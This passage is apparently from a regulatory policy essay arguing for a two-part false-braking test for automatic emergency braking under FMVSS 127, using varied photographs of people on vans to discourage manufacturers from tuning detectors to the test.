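The main argument for a compulsory false-braking test is that the present tests only encourage braking. Once FMVSS 127 applies, a manufacturer cannot sell a car that fails to brake for a dummy, but the official tests do not penalise a car that brakes for every poster. Requiring cars to avoid all contact at higher speeds will increase the pressure to brake on weak evidence.

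A basic false-braking test for pictured people would be cheap. A test team could put a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a van, park the van beside the lane, and drive the test car past it at 30 and 50 km/h. The car would fail if it braked harder than the existing limit of 0.25 g.

On its own, this test would be dangerous, because a car that ignored every figure near a van could pass it. It needs a second part in which a dummy stands in front of the same photograph and then steps into the lane. The car would have to drive past the picture and stop for the dummy.

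The objection is that manufacturers would tune their systems to the test. If the test always used the same photograph, a detector could learn to ignore it and pass while still braking for other posters. Penquitt and colleagues found signs of similar tuning to KITTI's labels. Tuning could do more harm here than in most tests, since a system that learns to ignore one kind of figure may also ignore real people who resemble it.

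Varying the photographs would solve much of this. A system that handles 90% of pictures correctly has a 90% chance of passing with one randomly chosen picture, but a 35% chance with ten and a 4% chance with 30. The dummy's clothes and posture should vary too. Otherwise, manufacturers could train the detector to recognise the dummy and treat every other figure beside a van as a picture.

Keeping the test photographs secret is harder to reconcile with American law, which requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms. Manufacturers certify their own cars, so they need to know beforehand what the cars have to do. FMVSS 127 already specifies some speeds as a range, such as 10 to 60 km/h, and NHTSA can test at any speed within it. A rule could do the same for pictures by specifying ranges of height, brightness, posture and distance from the lane, and letting the laboratory choose within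 them. Manufacturers would then have to prepare for every combination the rule allows.

The arguments for a varied, two-part test outweigh the objection to it, but an American requirement would be premature while NHTSA doubts that manufacturers can meet the existing pedestrian tests on time. Euro NCAP could try the test first, and the UN could add a pictured person to the false-braking scenarios for which manufacturers must already supply evidence. Trials would also show how many current cars brake for pictures.
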